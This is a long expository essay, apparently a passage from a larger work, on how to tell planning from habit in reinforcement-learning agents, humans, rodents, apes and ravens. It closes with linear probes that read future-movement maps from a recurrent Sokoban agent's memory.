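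It's debatable whether an agent with only a successor representation plans. It chooses based on predicted outcomes and their value at the time of choice. But it looks the predictions up, and it can't consider changing its later behavior, because $M$ assumes its old policy. This is awkward for the yes-or-no view, which needs a clear line between using a prediction and looking up an answer. I would draw the line by where the prediction comes from, because an agent that retrieves a stored forecast did the forecasting in advance and does only the evaluation at decision time.

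### Planning before the decision

An agent can also plan in the background, as Dyna does. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) describes this as a general loop. The agent acts for a while and uses what happens to update both its model and its values. It then takes $P$ planning steps, each of which updates its values from one imagined move. With $P=0$, it never uses the model, so the method is model-free.

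Suppose a Dyna agent is idle for a while after Test 1, and its model stores the reward of each place separately. It imagines moving from A to C and lowers the cached value of that move to 1. Then it imagines going left from S to A and lowers the cached value of going left to 1. When it next stands at S, it looks up the two cached values and goes right. If it had imagined the move from S first, it would have copied the old value of A and needed another pass.

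*Experience replay* replaces the model with a store of remembered moves, which the agent reuses to update its values. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that such a memory can be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model if it is queried only about moves the agent has made. They call both methods planning, because they define planning as using extra computation, but no new data, to improve predictions or behaviour. In a simple grid world, increasing the number of updates per real step improved a replay agent and a Dyna agent at similar rates. On Atari games, a replay-based agent learned from less data than an earlier agent that trained on the output of a learned model.

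In the maze, an agent that relies on replay alone fails Test 1 but can pass Test 2. After Test 1, its memory still contains the move from A to C with a reward of 10, and being put into C added no new move from A, so replay only confirms the old value. After Test 2, it has new memories of moving from A to D and from B to C. If these outweigh the old ones, replaying them together with the moves from S will correct its choice.

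Replay is also of little use for looking ahead from the present moment. Van Hasselt and colleagues explain that in a rich environment, the exact current state will usually not be in memory, and even if it is, the memory holds only the continuation that actually happened, while a model can generate others. They illustrated this in a grid world of four rooms, where an agent searched a learned model to a fixed depth and used cached values beyond it. Deeper search helped the agent finish 100 episodes in fewer steps.

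An agent that planned in the background can behave at S exactly like one that simulates two steps on the spot. Passing both tests therefore shows that the agent used a model at some point, but not that it used one when choosing its action. Success on a new Sokoban level is slightly better evidence that it did, because the agent cannot have rehearsed a level it has never seen.

### What people do when rewards or routes change

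Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, gave people tests much like the two in the maze. In the first experiment, 58 participants played 20 short games. In each game they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, until they knew which sequence led to the larger reward. Then they saw only the second and third pictures of each sequence. In eight games the rewards had been swapped, in eight others the second pictures now led to each other's third pictures, and in four nothing had changed. Finally, the participants rated which of the two starting pictures they preferred, although they had not seen either since the change.

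Each method makes a different prediction about how far the ratings should move. Cached values for the first pictures would not move in any game. Full simulation would correct them equally after both kinds of change. A mixture of cached values and full simulation would correct them less, but still equally. Only the successor representation makes a swap of rewards easier to absorb than a swap of routes. One-step lookahead predicts no difference here, because the participants began from the second picture in both cases and could update its cached value. (In Test 1, by contrast, the agent started in C, and the value of A stayed out of date.)

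The ratings moved further after a change of reward than after a change of route ($t(57) = 2.89$, $p < 0.01$). But they also moved clearly more after a change of route than in games without a change ($t(57) = 9.05$), which a pure successor representation cannot explain. A weighted combination of the successor representation and full simulation fitted the results better than either alone.

A simpler explanation would be that people use full simulation throughout but learn new routes more slowly than new rewards. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues added a third kind of change in their second experiment, which put the choices in the rooms of a castle. A large new reward made a different door the better choice in one of the middle rooms. Participants had to learn only about a reward, but that reward also changed which room they should expect to end up in. The successor representation fails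 in this case because its stored visits assume the old choice of door. If learning about routes had been the only difficulty, people should have done as well here as after an ordinary change of reward.

Of 115 people recruited online, 88 learned all the games well enough to be included. The odds that they switched their first choice were roughly twice as high after an ordinary change of reward as after either of the other changes, and the odds after those two did not differ detectably. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which uses the same three kinds of change, still considers the simpler explanation. It simulates a model-based learner with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes as a rival to the successor representation.

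The experiments show less clearly when people did the simulating. In the first experiment, participants took longer to answer after a change of route than after a change of reward, as they would if they sometimes worked out the new route when asked. But Momennejad and colleagues also consider that people might update a successor representation by replaying events before the question. Either process would produce partial success after a change of route.

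### How far ahead people look

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people use depth-limited lookahead, which they call "plan-until-habit". Most earlier experiments could not show it because their tasks, including the two-step task, had so few steps that a person could only plan to the end or not plan at all. Keramati and colleagues added a stage. Participants chose between two pictures, then made a second choice, and arrived at one of four final states, only one of which held a point. Each choice led to its usual destination with probability 0.7 and to a rarer one with probability 0.3. The point stayed in the same final state for about five trials on average, then moved to another.

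People's next first choice after winning a point shows how far ahead they had looked. A person relying on cached values would repeat the first choice because it had just led to a point. A person who looked one step ahead would aim for the middle state that came before the reward, and would repeat the first choice only if that choice usually led there. A person who planned both steps would aim for the final state where they had won the point. They would repeat the first choice if both moves had gone the usual way or both the rare way (two rare moves cancel out in this layout), and change it otherwise.

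Thirty students took part, half with 2 seconds for each response and half with 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of one-step and two-step lookahead, with no purely habitual part, best fit the first choice. The 0.7-second group relied more on one-step lookahead ($p < 0.01$ in the fitted model). A simpler comparison of how often people repeated a choice gave mostly the same result, though after unrewarded trials the groups did not differ in their use of one-step lookahead ($p = 0.9$).

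With fifteen people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is hard to explain if people either plan fully or follow habit. Keramati and colleagues conclude that these are the two extremes of a spectrum, which seems right for depth of planning. A mixture in their data does not show that anyone looks one and a half steps ahead, however. The person could look one step ahead on some trials and two on others, or combine two estimates on every trial.

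*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* derives a similar spectrum from a model in which an agent extends its search only while the expected improvement in its choice is worth the time. As practice makes the agent's cached values more accurate, further search improves its choices less, so it plans fewer steps ahead. The model therefore predicts a gradual change from planning to habit, whereas earlier theories predicted a switch.

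A model can also leave out detail. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, give the example of somebody in Massachusetts who craves ice cream from a shop in Lugo, Spain. That person thinks first of a flight, then of a taxi to the airport, and never of the individual steps to the door. The planner uses a coarse map and fills in only the next stretch. For a billion places arranged in nine levels of detail, they estimate that finding a plan this way takes about 19 units of time and memory, compared with a billion for searching the full map. However, a coarse map omits some direct connections, so the planner may miss a shortcut and take a longer route. Such an agent might plan very far ahead with a model that is wrong about many single steps.

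### When an agent must have a world model

In all these cases, somebody specified the model or assumed that people had one. We don't know whether a network trained only by reward has one. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal world model, because an agent can keep checking the world itself. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have one.

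Their theorem concerns an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can see fully. The chances of moving from one state to another stay fixed, there are at least two actions, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent receives a goal and chooses actions deterministically. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between sequences where completing either is enough. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of that depth or less

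$$\Pr(\text{success}) \geq (1-\delta) \times \Pr(\text{success of the best possible agent})$$

Nothing in this definition refers to the agent's training or internal structure. The theorem states that for $n > 1$, its choices alone determine an estimate $\hat{P}$ of every transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

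Richens and colleagues recover the estimate by giving the agent either-or goals and observing which half it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We could ask the agent to press the button a hundred times and have the door open either at most 30 times or more than 30 times. Each option would start with a different move, so the agent's first move would show which one it chose. A competent agent chooses the option more likely to succeed. If we vary the number 30 and find where the agent's choice changes, we learn roughly how often the door opens.

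The bound tightens as the agent becomes more competent or can handle deeper goals. For a transition with probability 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, the error is at most about 0.11. At a depth of 201, the bound is half that. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one ($\delta = 0.9$) needs a depth of 451 to match the first agent's bound at 51. The bound is less informative for rare events. For a transition with probability 0.01, the first agent's error could be about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so even a capable agent's world model may contain almost no information about unlikely outcomes.

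The guarantee does not hold for short-sighted agents, whose goals must be met by the very next state. In a second theorem, Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent always acts optimally, its choices put no useful limit on the transition probabilities. A choice between two actions shows at most which is more likely to work, and the agent makes the same choice whether the chances are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.02 and 0.01. Longer goals provide more information about the probabilities because they make the agent's choice depend on how often something happens.

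"Short-sighted" refers here to an agent's goals, not to how it computes. The cached-value agent in the maze pursues a reward two moves away without predicting anything. The theorem doesn't apply to it either, because the proof relies mostly on an agent having a variety of goals, and this agent has only one. From the fact that it goes left at S, we can infer very little about where left leads.

Richens and colleagues found that, in practice, they could relax the assumption that an agent is competent at every goal. They trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply to them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A later paper, *General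 Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim, as its title states, beyond fully observed environments.

None of this shows that the agent uses its model to choose actions. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem proves the policy encodes a model but leaves open whether the agent plans with it. The look-up table described earlier, extended to cover every goal, would fully satisfy the theorem's conditions. Anyone could extract an accurate world model from its entries, but an agent that reads them predicts nothing. The successor representation is a milder case. Because $M$ is the inverse of $I - \gamma T$, a mathematician could use it to recover the one-step transitions under the agent's usual policy. The agent never does this calculation, which is why it goes wrong in Test 2.

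The theorem also does not directly cover the Sokoban agents, because a box in a corner stays there, so many states cannot be reached from others, and because the agents are trained on one fixed objective instead of a range of goals. Researchers have to look inside the agents to find out whether they have a world model and whether they use it to choose actions. Richens and colleagues warn that tests based on editing activations can be circular, because expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to an edit is close to assuming that it already has a causal model. This is less of a concern when researchers measure whether the agent adapts and compare the result with random edits, as Bush and colleagues did.

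When a probe reads, for every square, whether the agent will later step there, it is reading something close to a row of $M$. On a familiar board, the agent could have stored that row. On a board it has never seen, it has no stored row, so the network must produce the forecast from the layout, perhaps with the help of a transition model in its weights. It could recognise kinds of layout and the paths that usually go with them, or it could extend a path one square at a time and check where it leads. The probe would read the same finished forecast in both cases, so it can't show which method the network used.

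## Planning and habit in animals and people

Psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone trained a neural network. A rat that runs directly to its food may be using a mental map of the maze, or it may have learned which way to turn at each corner, and its path looks the same either way. Over the past century, researchers have devised tests to tell the two apart and, more recently, ways to estimate how much each contributes to a choice.

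### From mazes to levers

In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theories in psychology explained learning as the strengthening of connections between stimuli and responses. Dolan and Dayan recount that a favourite analogy was a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Edward Tolman argued that rats learn something more like a map. Part of the evidence was *latent learning*. Rats that had explored a maze without finding food later learned the way to food faster than rats new to the maze. No reward had followed any of their earlier turns, so they must have learned something about the maze itself. Tolman and his colleagues also tested whether rats could use shortcuts and find detours around obstacles.

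The rats could have known the layout without searching it before each turn, since a successor representation built up during the exploration would also have helped them once there was food to find. A better hint of search was that rats often stopped at junctions and looked back and forth. Those that did this more learned better, and they did it less as training went on, which suggested that routine was replacing search. Much later, neural evidence came from recordings of *place cells*, neurons that fire when the animal is at a particular spot. These cells are in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. At a junction, their activity can sweep ahead along the paths the rat might take, and the sweeps correlate with the path it then chooses.

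It is hard to control what an animal responds to in a maze, so the next generation of researchers used levers and a procedure called *outcome devaluation*. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version with two levers. An animal learns that the left lever delivers pellets of one flavour and the right lever pellets of another. Then, away from the levers, the experimenter makes one flavour unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. The animal then returns to the levers, which no longer deliver anything. If it predicts what each lever produces, it will prefer the lever for the flavour that is still good. If it relies on cached values, it will press both as before, because nothing has happened at either lever to change those values.

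The last stage has to take place without pellets, because an animal that received the spoiled flavour again could learn from that to stop pressing. The second lever controls for a general loss of appetite, which would reduce pressing on both levers.

The result depends heavily on the amount of training. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) describe an experiment by Adams in which rats pressed a single lever for food that the experimenters later paired with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. Tricomi and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Gershman and colleagues also mention virtual-maze studies in which most participants, after repeating a route nine times, overlooked half of the shortcuts that then became available.

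A rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food is clearly not choosing by the present value of the outcome. A rat that stops is harder to interpret. It could be relying on a successor representation, which would be enough because only the reward has changed, and it needs to predict only one step ahead. The test can therefore detect whether a choice depends on any prediction of its outcome, but it reveals little about how far ahead or how elaborately the animal plans.

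### Two controllers and an arbiter

Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues argued that planned and habitual behaviour come from two separate systems. Studies of rats with brain damage support this view. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, helps to select actions. Rats with damage to its dorsomedial part, near the middle, form habits early, whereas rats with damage to its dorsolateral part, towards the side, remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Two regions of the rat's frontal cortex show a similar contrast.

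In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed a rule for which of two systems controls behavior. One system estimates the value of each action by planning with a world model, the other by looking up cached values, and the system with the less uncertain estimate takes control. Early in training, cached values are poor because information about a reward spreads back through them slowly. A planner does better at first because it can apply each new observation to every decision it affects. But planning far ahead takes a lot of computation, and stopping the search early causes errors that practice does not remove.

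As an invented example of the handover, suppose that after $n$ trials the cached estimate has an error variance of $8/n$, and the planner's estimate has a variance of $1/n + 0.1$, where the 0.1 comes from cutting the search short. After 10 trials the variances are 0.8 and 0.2, so the planner controls behavior. The variances are equal after 70 trials, and from then on the cached values control behavior because their variance is lower. This would explain why Adams's rats became insensitive to devaluation with training.

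Under this rule, a single controller makes each decision, so planning is all-or-nothing each time. It is a matter of degree only across many decisions, where one controller is selected more often than the other. Plan-until-habit differs because it combines a few steps of prediction with cached values in a single estimate.

### The two-step task

A devaluation test yields very little data, because the animal soon learns that the levers no longer deliver anything. Daw, Gershman and colleagues therefore designed what is now called the *two-step task*, in which values change all the time and every trial provides some evidence (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

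Each trial starts with a choice between two options, A and B. Option A leads to screen *a* 70 percent of the time (the common transition) and to screen *b* 30 percent of the time (the rare transition). For option B the percentages are reversed. Each of these screens offers two more options, and each of those four has its own chance of paying out money. The chances of a payout drift slowly, so people have to keep learning, but the transition probabilities never change.

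The most informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose that somebody chooses A, lands unexpectedly on *b* and wins. A person who relies on cached values will become more likely to choose A again, because A was followed by a reward. A planner will reason that *b* is now worth more and that B is the better way to get there, and so will become more likely to switch. The two strategies make these predictions for the next first choice:

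| What happened on the last trial | Cached values | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | **Switch** |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | **Repeat** |

To estimate how much each strategy contributes, Daw and colleagues calculated both sets of values and mixed them:

$$Q(x) = w\,Q_{\text{plan}}(x) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{cached}}(x)$$

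Here $x$ is one of the two first options. With $w=1$ the person only plans, and with $w=0$ the person uses only cached values. Higher-valued options are then more likely choices:

$$\Pr(x) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x) + \nu\,\mathbf{1}(x = \text{last choice})}}{\sum_{y} e^{\beta Q(y) + \nu\,\mathbf{1}(y = \text{last choice})}}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how consistently the person picks the better option, and $\nu$ allows for a tendency to repeat the last choice regardless of the outcome. Fitting the model means searching for the values of $w$, $\beta$, $\nu$ and the learning rates that make the person's whole sequence of choices most probable.

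In the earlier example, a person chose A, landed on *b* and won. For simplicity, each screen has a single value. All values start at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, so the win raises the value of *b* to 0.6. A planner now values A at $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.53$ and B at 0.57. The cached values are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, if the final reward directly updates the value of the first choice. With $\beta = 5$ and no tendency to repeat choices, a pure planner would choose A again with probability 0.45, and a person who used only cached values would do so with probability 0.62. Because these probabilities are so close, estimating $w$ reliably takes many trials.

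Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each. Rewards made people more likely to repeat their first choice overall, as expected if they relied on cached values, but this effect was smaller after a rare transition, as expected if they planned. The median weight on planning, $w$, was 0.39. A mixture of the two strategies explained the choices better than either alone, though people varied a good deal. Of the 17, 14 showed a positive effect of reward, 10 showed the planning pattern, and 7 showed both.

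Brain scans of the participants raised doubts about whether the two systems are separate. Earlier studies had linked activity in the ventral striatum to the errors that update cached values, so Daw and colleagues expected it to show no trace of planning. Instead, the activity reflected both cached and planned values, and it reflected planned values more in people with a higher $w$. One possible explanation, which Dolan and Dayan mention, is that the planning system trains the cached values, much as Dyna does. In that case, some of what looks like competition between two controllers at the moment of choice would be the result of earlier background planning.

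### Whether the weight measures a degree of planning

Daw and colleagues' analysis uses a weight, $w$, to place each person on a continuum between the two strategies. Even if the task worked perfectly, $w$ would not be a simple measure of how much somebody plans. Morris and Cushman (2019) point out in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* that the formula does not show whether people switch between the strategies or blend them, so a weight of 0.39 could describe how often somebody plans or how much planning contributes to each choice. Nor does $w$ measure how far ahead somebody looks, because only one more choice follows the first.

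A low weight may also mean that planning brought too little benefit to justify the effort. Akam and colleagues simulated the original task with the best settings for each strategy. The planner won on 55.7 percent of trials and an agent with only cached values won on 55.8 percent, so someone who was able to plan had no financial reason to do it.

The more serious problem is that agents which don't plan can behave like planners. Akam and colleagues demonstrated this in a simplified version of the task, with one option on each second screen and common transitions on 80 percent of trials. The chances of winning were 80 percent on one screen and 20 percent on the other, and swapped from time to time. One of their simulated agents stores separate cached values for A and B for each possible result of the last trial (a win on *a*, a loss on *a*, a win on *b*, a loss on *b*). With practice, it learns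 to choose B after a win on *b*. So when A unexpectedly leads to *b* and the agent wins, it switches to B, as a planner would, without predicting anything. A second agent keeps a running estimate of which screen is currently better and has a fixed choice for each case. This too looks very much like planning, and both agents win more often than an agent with ordinary cached values.

Such rules are worth learning, and animals that need long training have time to learn them. Later experiments provided direct evidence that mice use strategies of this kind in a two-step task.

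Even an agent with ordinary cached values can produce the planner's pattern. In the simplified version, an agent that makes the better first choice usually sees either a common transition and a win, or a rare transition and a loss. It will probably repeat that choice because it already valued the option highly. A planner repeats its choice after the same combinations, so the analysis makes the agent look like a planner. Akam and colleagues confirmed that the analysis gives the right answer if it also accounts for whether the choice was the better one. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, likewise found that fairly small changes to the design can make agents that don't plan look like planners.

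Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine raised the opposite possibility, that what looks like habit is really planning. People may join actions into sequences, as they do when they tie their shoes, and then plan with whole sequences. Suppose someone decides at the start of a trial to press left twice, whichever screen comes up. The transition happens to be rare, and she wins. She learns only that pressing left twice won money, so she does it again on the next trial. Her first press is the one we would expect from cached values, but she chose it by predicting the outcome of the whole sequence.

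Rules that respond to cues make $w$ too high, and planned sequences make it too low, so a weight of 0.39 could come from someone who plans much more than that or not at all.

### The case for keeping the distinction

Researchers who find the distinction useful have responded mostly by improving the task. Morris and Cushman replaced the chance of winning with a number of points between −5 and 5, which drifted separately for each of the four final options. They also made the results screen show clearly which option had earned the points. Someone who plans with sequences can then tell where a good result came from and should pick the first option that usually leads there. In simulations, agents that planned with sequences no longer showed the sign of cached values, a general tendency to repeat the first choice after a reward. The 96 people in the experiment still showed this tendency, along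 with the sign of planning.

People also used action sequences. After a reward, those who repeated their first choice tended to repeat their second one too, even when they had reached a different screen, and they responded faster when they did. Dezfouli and Balleine were therefore right about sequences, but sequences don't explain all the behavior that seems to come from cached values.

Another change makes planning harder to imitate with rules that respond to cues. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a swap, an agent that has learned to choose B after a win on *b* starts to go wrong, because B no longer usually leads to *b*. A planner only has to update its model. A rule might still work if its cue included recent transitions, which a recurrent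 network could keep in its memory.

Other evidence supports the distinction between planning and habit. Damage to different parts of the striatum has opposite effects on sensitivity to devaluation, which would be surprising if planning and habit were the same process. A demanding second task makes people rely much more on cached values in the two-step task, as expected if planning takes working memory. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because distraction might also impair a rule that depends on remembering the previous trial.

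None of this shows that there are exactly two processes. *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* (O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues, 2020) discusses reviews that question whether cached values have much to do with habit. A cached value is an estimate of reward, but a habit is defined by its persistence after the reward has lost its value. On this view, planning and cached values both belong to goal-directed behaviour, and habits come from a separate process that strengthens an action just because the animal repeats it. A single weight between planning and cached values would then leave out true habits.

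O'Reilly and colleagues propose a single system that can produce the whole range from habit to planning. In their computer model of the frontal cortex and basal ganglia (a group of structures that includes the striatum), one component proposes a plan suited to the current situation and goal. A second predicts the plan's outcome, and a third accepts or rejects the plan. If the third rejects it, the first proposes another and the cycle repeats. When there is little time or little at stake, the model can accept the first proposal without predicting anything, which amounts to a habit. With more time, it can consider several proposals and predict further ahead for each. The amount of planning depends on how many cycles the system runs and how much it predicts in each one.

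The model shows that a continuum between habit and planning does not require two controllers and an arbiter. It does not establish whether brains work this way, and the effects of brain damage are easier to explain if the circuits are at least partly separate. The model also keeps a yes-or-no distinction between making no predictions and making some, because at the bottom of its range it accepts a proposal without any prediction.

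### Mice in changing mazes

With only two first options, many different strategies lead to the same choice. A task with more possible routes gives researchers more opportunities to tell those strategies apart. Pereira, Godinho and colleagues (2026) returned to mazes for this reason in *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*. Their apparatus has 36 small towers in a six-by-six grid, joined by walkways that the experimenters can remove. On each trial, a randomly chosen tower lights up, and the mouse gets water if it goes there and pokes its nose into a port. Then another tower lights up. There are 1,260 combinations of starting tower and goal, so a mouse cannot do well by repeating one route.

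The mouse could also simply head towards the light. Pereira and colleagues call this vector navigation. The alternative is to take the shortest path along the walkways, which they call structure-based navigation. The two strategies often lead to the same moves. To find mazes where they don't, the researchers generated 170,000 layouts by computer and counted how often the moves differed in each. The layouts where they differed most often were mostly one long corridor folded into the grid, where the mouse has little to decide except which way to go. The researchers therefore used one maze of this kind (Maze A) and another with more varied features where the moves still differed fairly often (Maze B).

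After a pilot with eight mice, the researchers trained eight others on four mazes in succession. The first had all its walkways, the second was designed by hand, and the last two were Mazes A and B. They recorded 59,651 journeys with 282,855 choice points. They focused on junctions where the light lay in one direction and the shortest path in another, and counted only the first visit on each journey, so that a mouse got no credit for correcting an earlier mistake.

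In the hand-designed maze, the mice chose the shortest path only slightly more often than chance on the first day, but much more often on the second. In Mazes A and B, they chose it at rates well above chance from the first day.

Pereira and colleagues also estimated how strongly each strategy influenced the choices. They gave every possible move $m$ a score:

$$\beta_S\,\Delta d_{\text{path}}(m) + \beta_V\,\Delta d_{\text{straight}}(m) + \beta_B\,\mathbf{1}(m \text{ is not a U-turn})$$

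The first two terms measure how much closer the move brings the mouse to the goal, along the walkways and in a straight line. The third accounts for the fact that mice rarely turn back. The higher a move's score, the more likely the mouse is to make it. Both distances influenced the mice's choices, but distance along the walkways had much more influence. Its influence also grew as the mice gained experience of a maze, while the influence of straight-line distance did not clearly change.

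Practice made the mice's behaviour more flexible, whereas it had made that of Adams's rats less so. This was probably because the goal kept changing, so a habit would have been of little use to the mice. They may just have come to know the maze better, however, without planning more as time went on.

The experiment is strong evidence that the mice were not following fixed routes or only heading for the light. Ordinary cached values would also have a hard time explaining the results, because a mouse would need a separate set for every goal and would have to relearn them in each new maze. Pereira and colleagues think this unlikely, given how quickly the mice learned. But $\beta_S$ does not measure how much a mouse simulates. A mouse that stored the path distance between every pair of towers, and moved to whichever neighbour was nearest the goal, would score as highly as one that imagined whole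 routes. Pereira and colleagues mention both possibilities, as well as networks whose internal activity settles on a future path, and say that further work is needed to decide between them.

### Apes and ravens that save tools

Mice in the maze can at least see the light at their goal. Apes and ravens have chosen tools for tasks that were out of reach at the time, which looks more like human foresight. In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans save tools for future use. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes their experiments in detail. The apes first learned to use a tube to get a reward out of an apparatus, or a hook to reach a bottle. The experimenters then blocked access to the reward and let each ape choose between the useful tool and three useless objects. The ape had to leave the room with its choice. When it came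 back 1 or 14 hours later, it could get the reward if it had taken the right tool.

Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath ran a similar study with ravens in 2017. The birds learned to get food by dropping a stone into an apparatus and by trading a bottle cap with a person. They later had to choose the stone or the bottle cap from among useless objects, 15 minutes or 17 hours before they could use it. In some tests, the alternatives included a small piece of food they could eat immediately. The ravens generally chose the stone or the bottle cap, and in the last parts of the study they almost always did.

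Lind asked whether animals could do all this without imagining the future. His simulated animals store two kinds of value. One, $v_{S \to B}$, is the value of doing $B$ when they perceive $S$. The other, $c_S$, is the value that the object or situation $S$ has acquired by leading to good things. When doing $B$ in situation $S$ leads to situation $S'$, both change:

$$\Delta v_{S \to B} = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + c_{S'} - v_{S \to B}), \qquad \Delta c_S = \alpha\,(u_{S'} + c_{S'} - c_S)$$

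Here $u_{S'}$ is the inborn value of the new situation, which is high for food and zero for a stone. Lind set the learning rate $\alpha$ to 0.2 and the value of the food to 6. If acquired values start at zero, the first success with the apparatus gives the apparatus a value of 1.2. The next time the animal brings the stone to the apparatus, the stone's value rises to 0.24, and the time after that to 0.62. After enough practice, the stone is worth nearly as much as the food. An animal choosing between objects will then take the stone over a small piece of food, because the stone has become attractive in itself.

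Lind ran 500 simulated animals through the training and tests of each study. They preferred the useful objects, as the real animals did. The simulations also reproduced the ravens' greater success, which Lind attributes to the ravens' longer training and to their earlier experience that the useless objects brought no reward. But the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, perhaps because real ravens had a lifetime of other experience. When Lind removed the acquired values, the simulated animals failed.

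The match was poorest for a test that Mulcahy and Call had included to rule out conditioning, in which an ape that brought the tool back got a reward without having to use it. The apes brought it back in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call reasoned that if the apes were simply repeating an action that led to reward, they should have done as well here as in the other tests. Lind replies that learning by association would also be slow in this test, because the reward came long after the ape picked up the tool and was less clearly connected with the tool.

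The experimenters rewarded correct choices throughout both studies, which makes it hard to separate foresight from what the animals learned during the experiments. Lind concludes only that one cannot rule out learning by association. His result shows that choosing the right tool doesn't prove foresight, but it is not evidence that apes and ravens lack foresight.

Part of the dispute is about what "planning" means. In a 2018 reply to earlier critics, Osvath and Kabadayi defined flexible planning as making decisions about futures "outside one's current sensory scope", in areas where the animal has no inborn predisposition, which excludes birds that hide food by instinct. Lind points out that his simulated animals satisfy this definition, since they choose a stone for the sake of food that isn't there. He also says that they cannot simulate different outcomes. They therefore plan by Osvath and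 Kabadayi's definition but not by one that requires an agent to predict outcomes when it chooses. Taken literally, the broader definition might also cover Adams's overtrained rats, which pressed a lever for food they could not see.

A devaluation test could show whether ravens rely on more than acquired values. After the usual training, an experimenter could make the food unattractive, without the stone or the apparatus present, and then offer the choice of objects with no further rewards. Lind recommends tests without rewards for much the same reason. His simulated ravens would still take the stone, because nothing would have changed its value. A raven that chose the stone because it expected that particular food should now leave it alone. Even a raven that did so might only have remembered which food goes with the stone, without imagining the steps in between.

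## Where a small recurrent agent stores its plan

Researchers can read every number in a DRC agent's memory, whereas they can only infer what a raven expects from its behavior. Finding a plan in that memory is still difficult, because on an 8-by-8 board the cell states of DRC(3,3) contain 6,144 numbers, and training doesn't assign a meaning to any of them. Researchers first have to guess what form a plan might take.

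### Two maps of future movement

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan for Sokoban would consist of facts about individual squares, because what happens to a square depends mostly on its neighbours. They looked for two such facts. The *agent approach direction* of a square is the direction from which the agent will next enter it. The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

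In a corridor with squares numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, the agent is on 2, a box is on 3 and the target is on 6. The agent solves the puzzle by stepping right three times. The box leaves squares 3, 4 and 5, so their push direction is "right", and the push direction of every other square is "never". The agent enters the same three squares from the left. After the first step it is on 3 and won't come back, so that square's push direction and entry direction both change to "never". Over a whole board, the push directions and entry directions form two maps of what the agent has yet to do. If the agent will enter a square twice, the map shows only the next visit.

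Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 more, from levels outside the agent's training set. They trained separate probes for each layer, using its cell state after the last of the three ticks.

The agent never enters most squares again, so a probe could be very accurate just by answering "never" every time. Bush and colleagues therefore used a score called macro F1. Let $P$ be the share of a probe's "left" answers that are correct, and $R$ the share of the squares whose true answer is "left" that it finds. The score for "left" is

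$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average of this score over all five answers. If 90 percent of squares are "never", a probe that always gives that answer is 90 percent accurate, but its macro F1 is only 0.19.

At every layer and for both maps, the probes on the memory did far better than the baseline probes on the raw board. The board also contains the information, since it determines everything a trained agent will do if it always takes its highest-scoring action, but the baseline probes cannot do the computation needed to extract it.

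Bush and colleagues also tried larger probes, which read a 3-by-3 patch of squares and had 1,440 weights instead of 160. These did only slightly better than the one-square probes, whereas they should have done much better if the network spread its forecast for one square over the surrounding positions. The same enlargement helped the baseline considerably, so the neighbouring squares do contain useful facts about the board, but the memory at the central square apparently already reflected those facts. A forecast about a square can therefore be read from that square's own position in the memory, about equally well in each of the three layers.

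When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed paths from particular boxes to particular targets. In some levels, the paths formed a complete solution early in the episode. Many of the maps had mistakes, which usually disappeared within a few moves. The map of box pushes had fewer mistakes than the map of the agent's own steps. Mistakes in the latter tended to occur where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues take this to mean that the agent mainly plans the boxes' routes and adds its own walking where necessary.

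### Sending the agent the long way round

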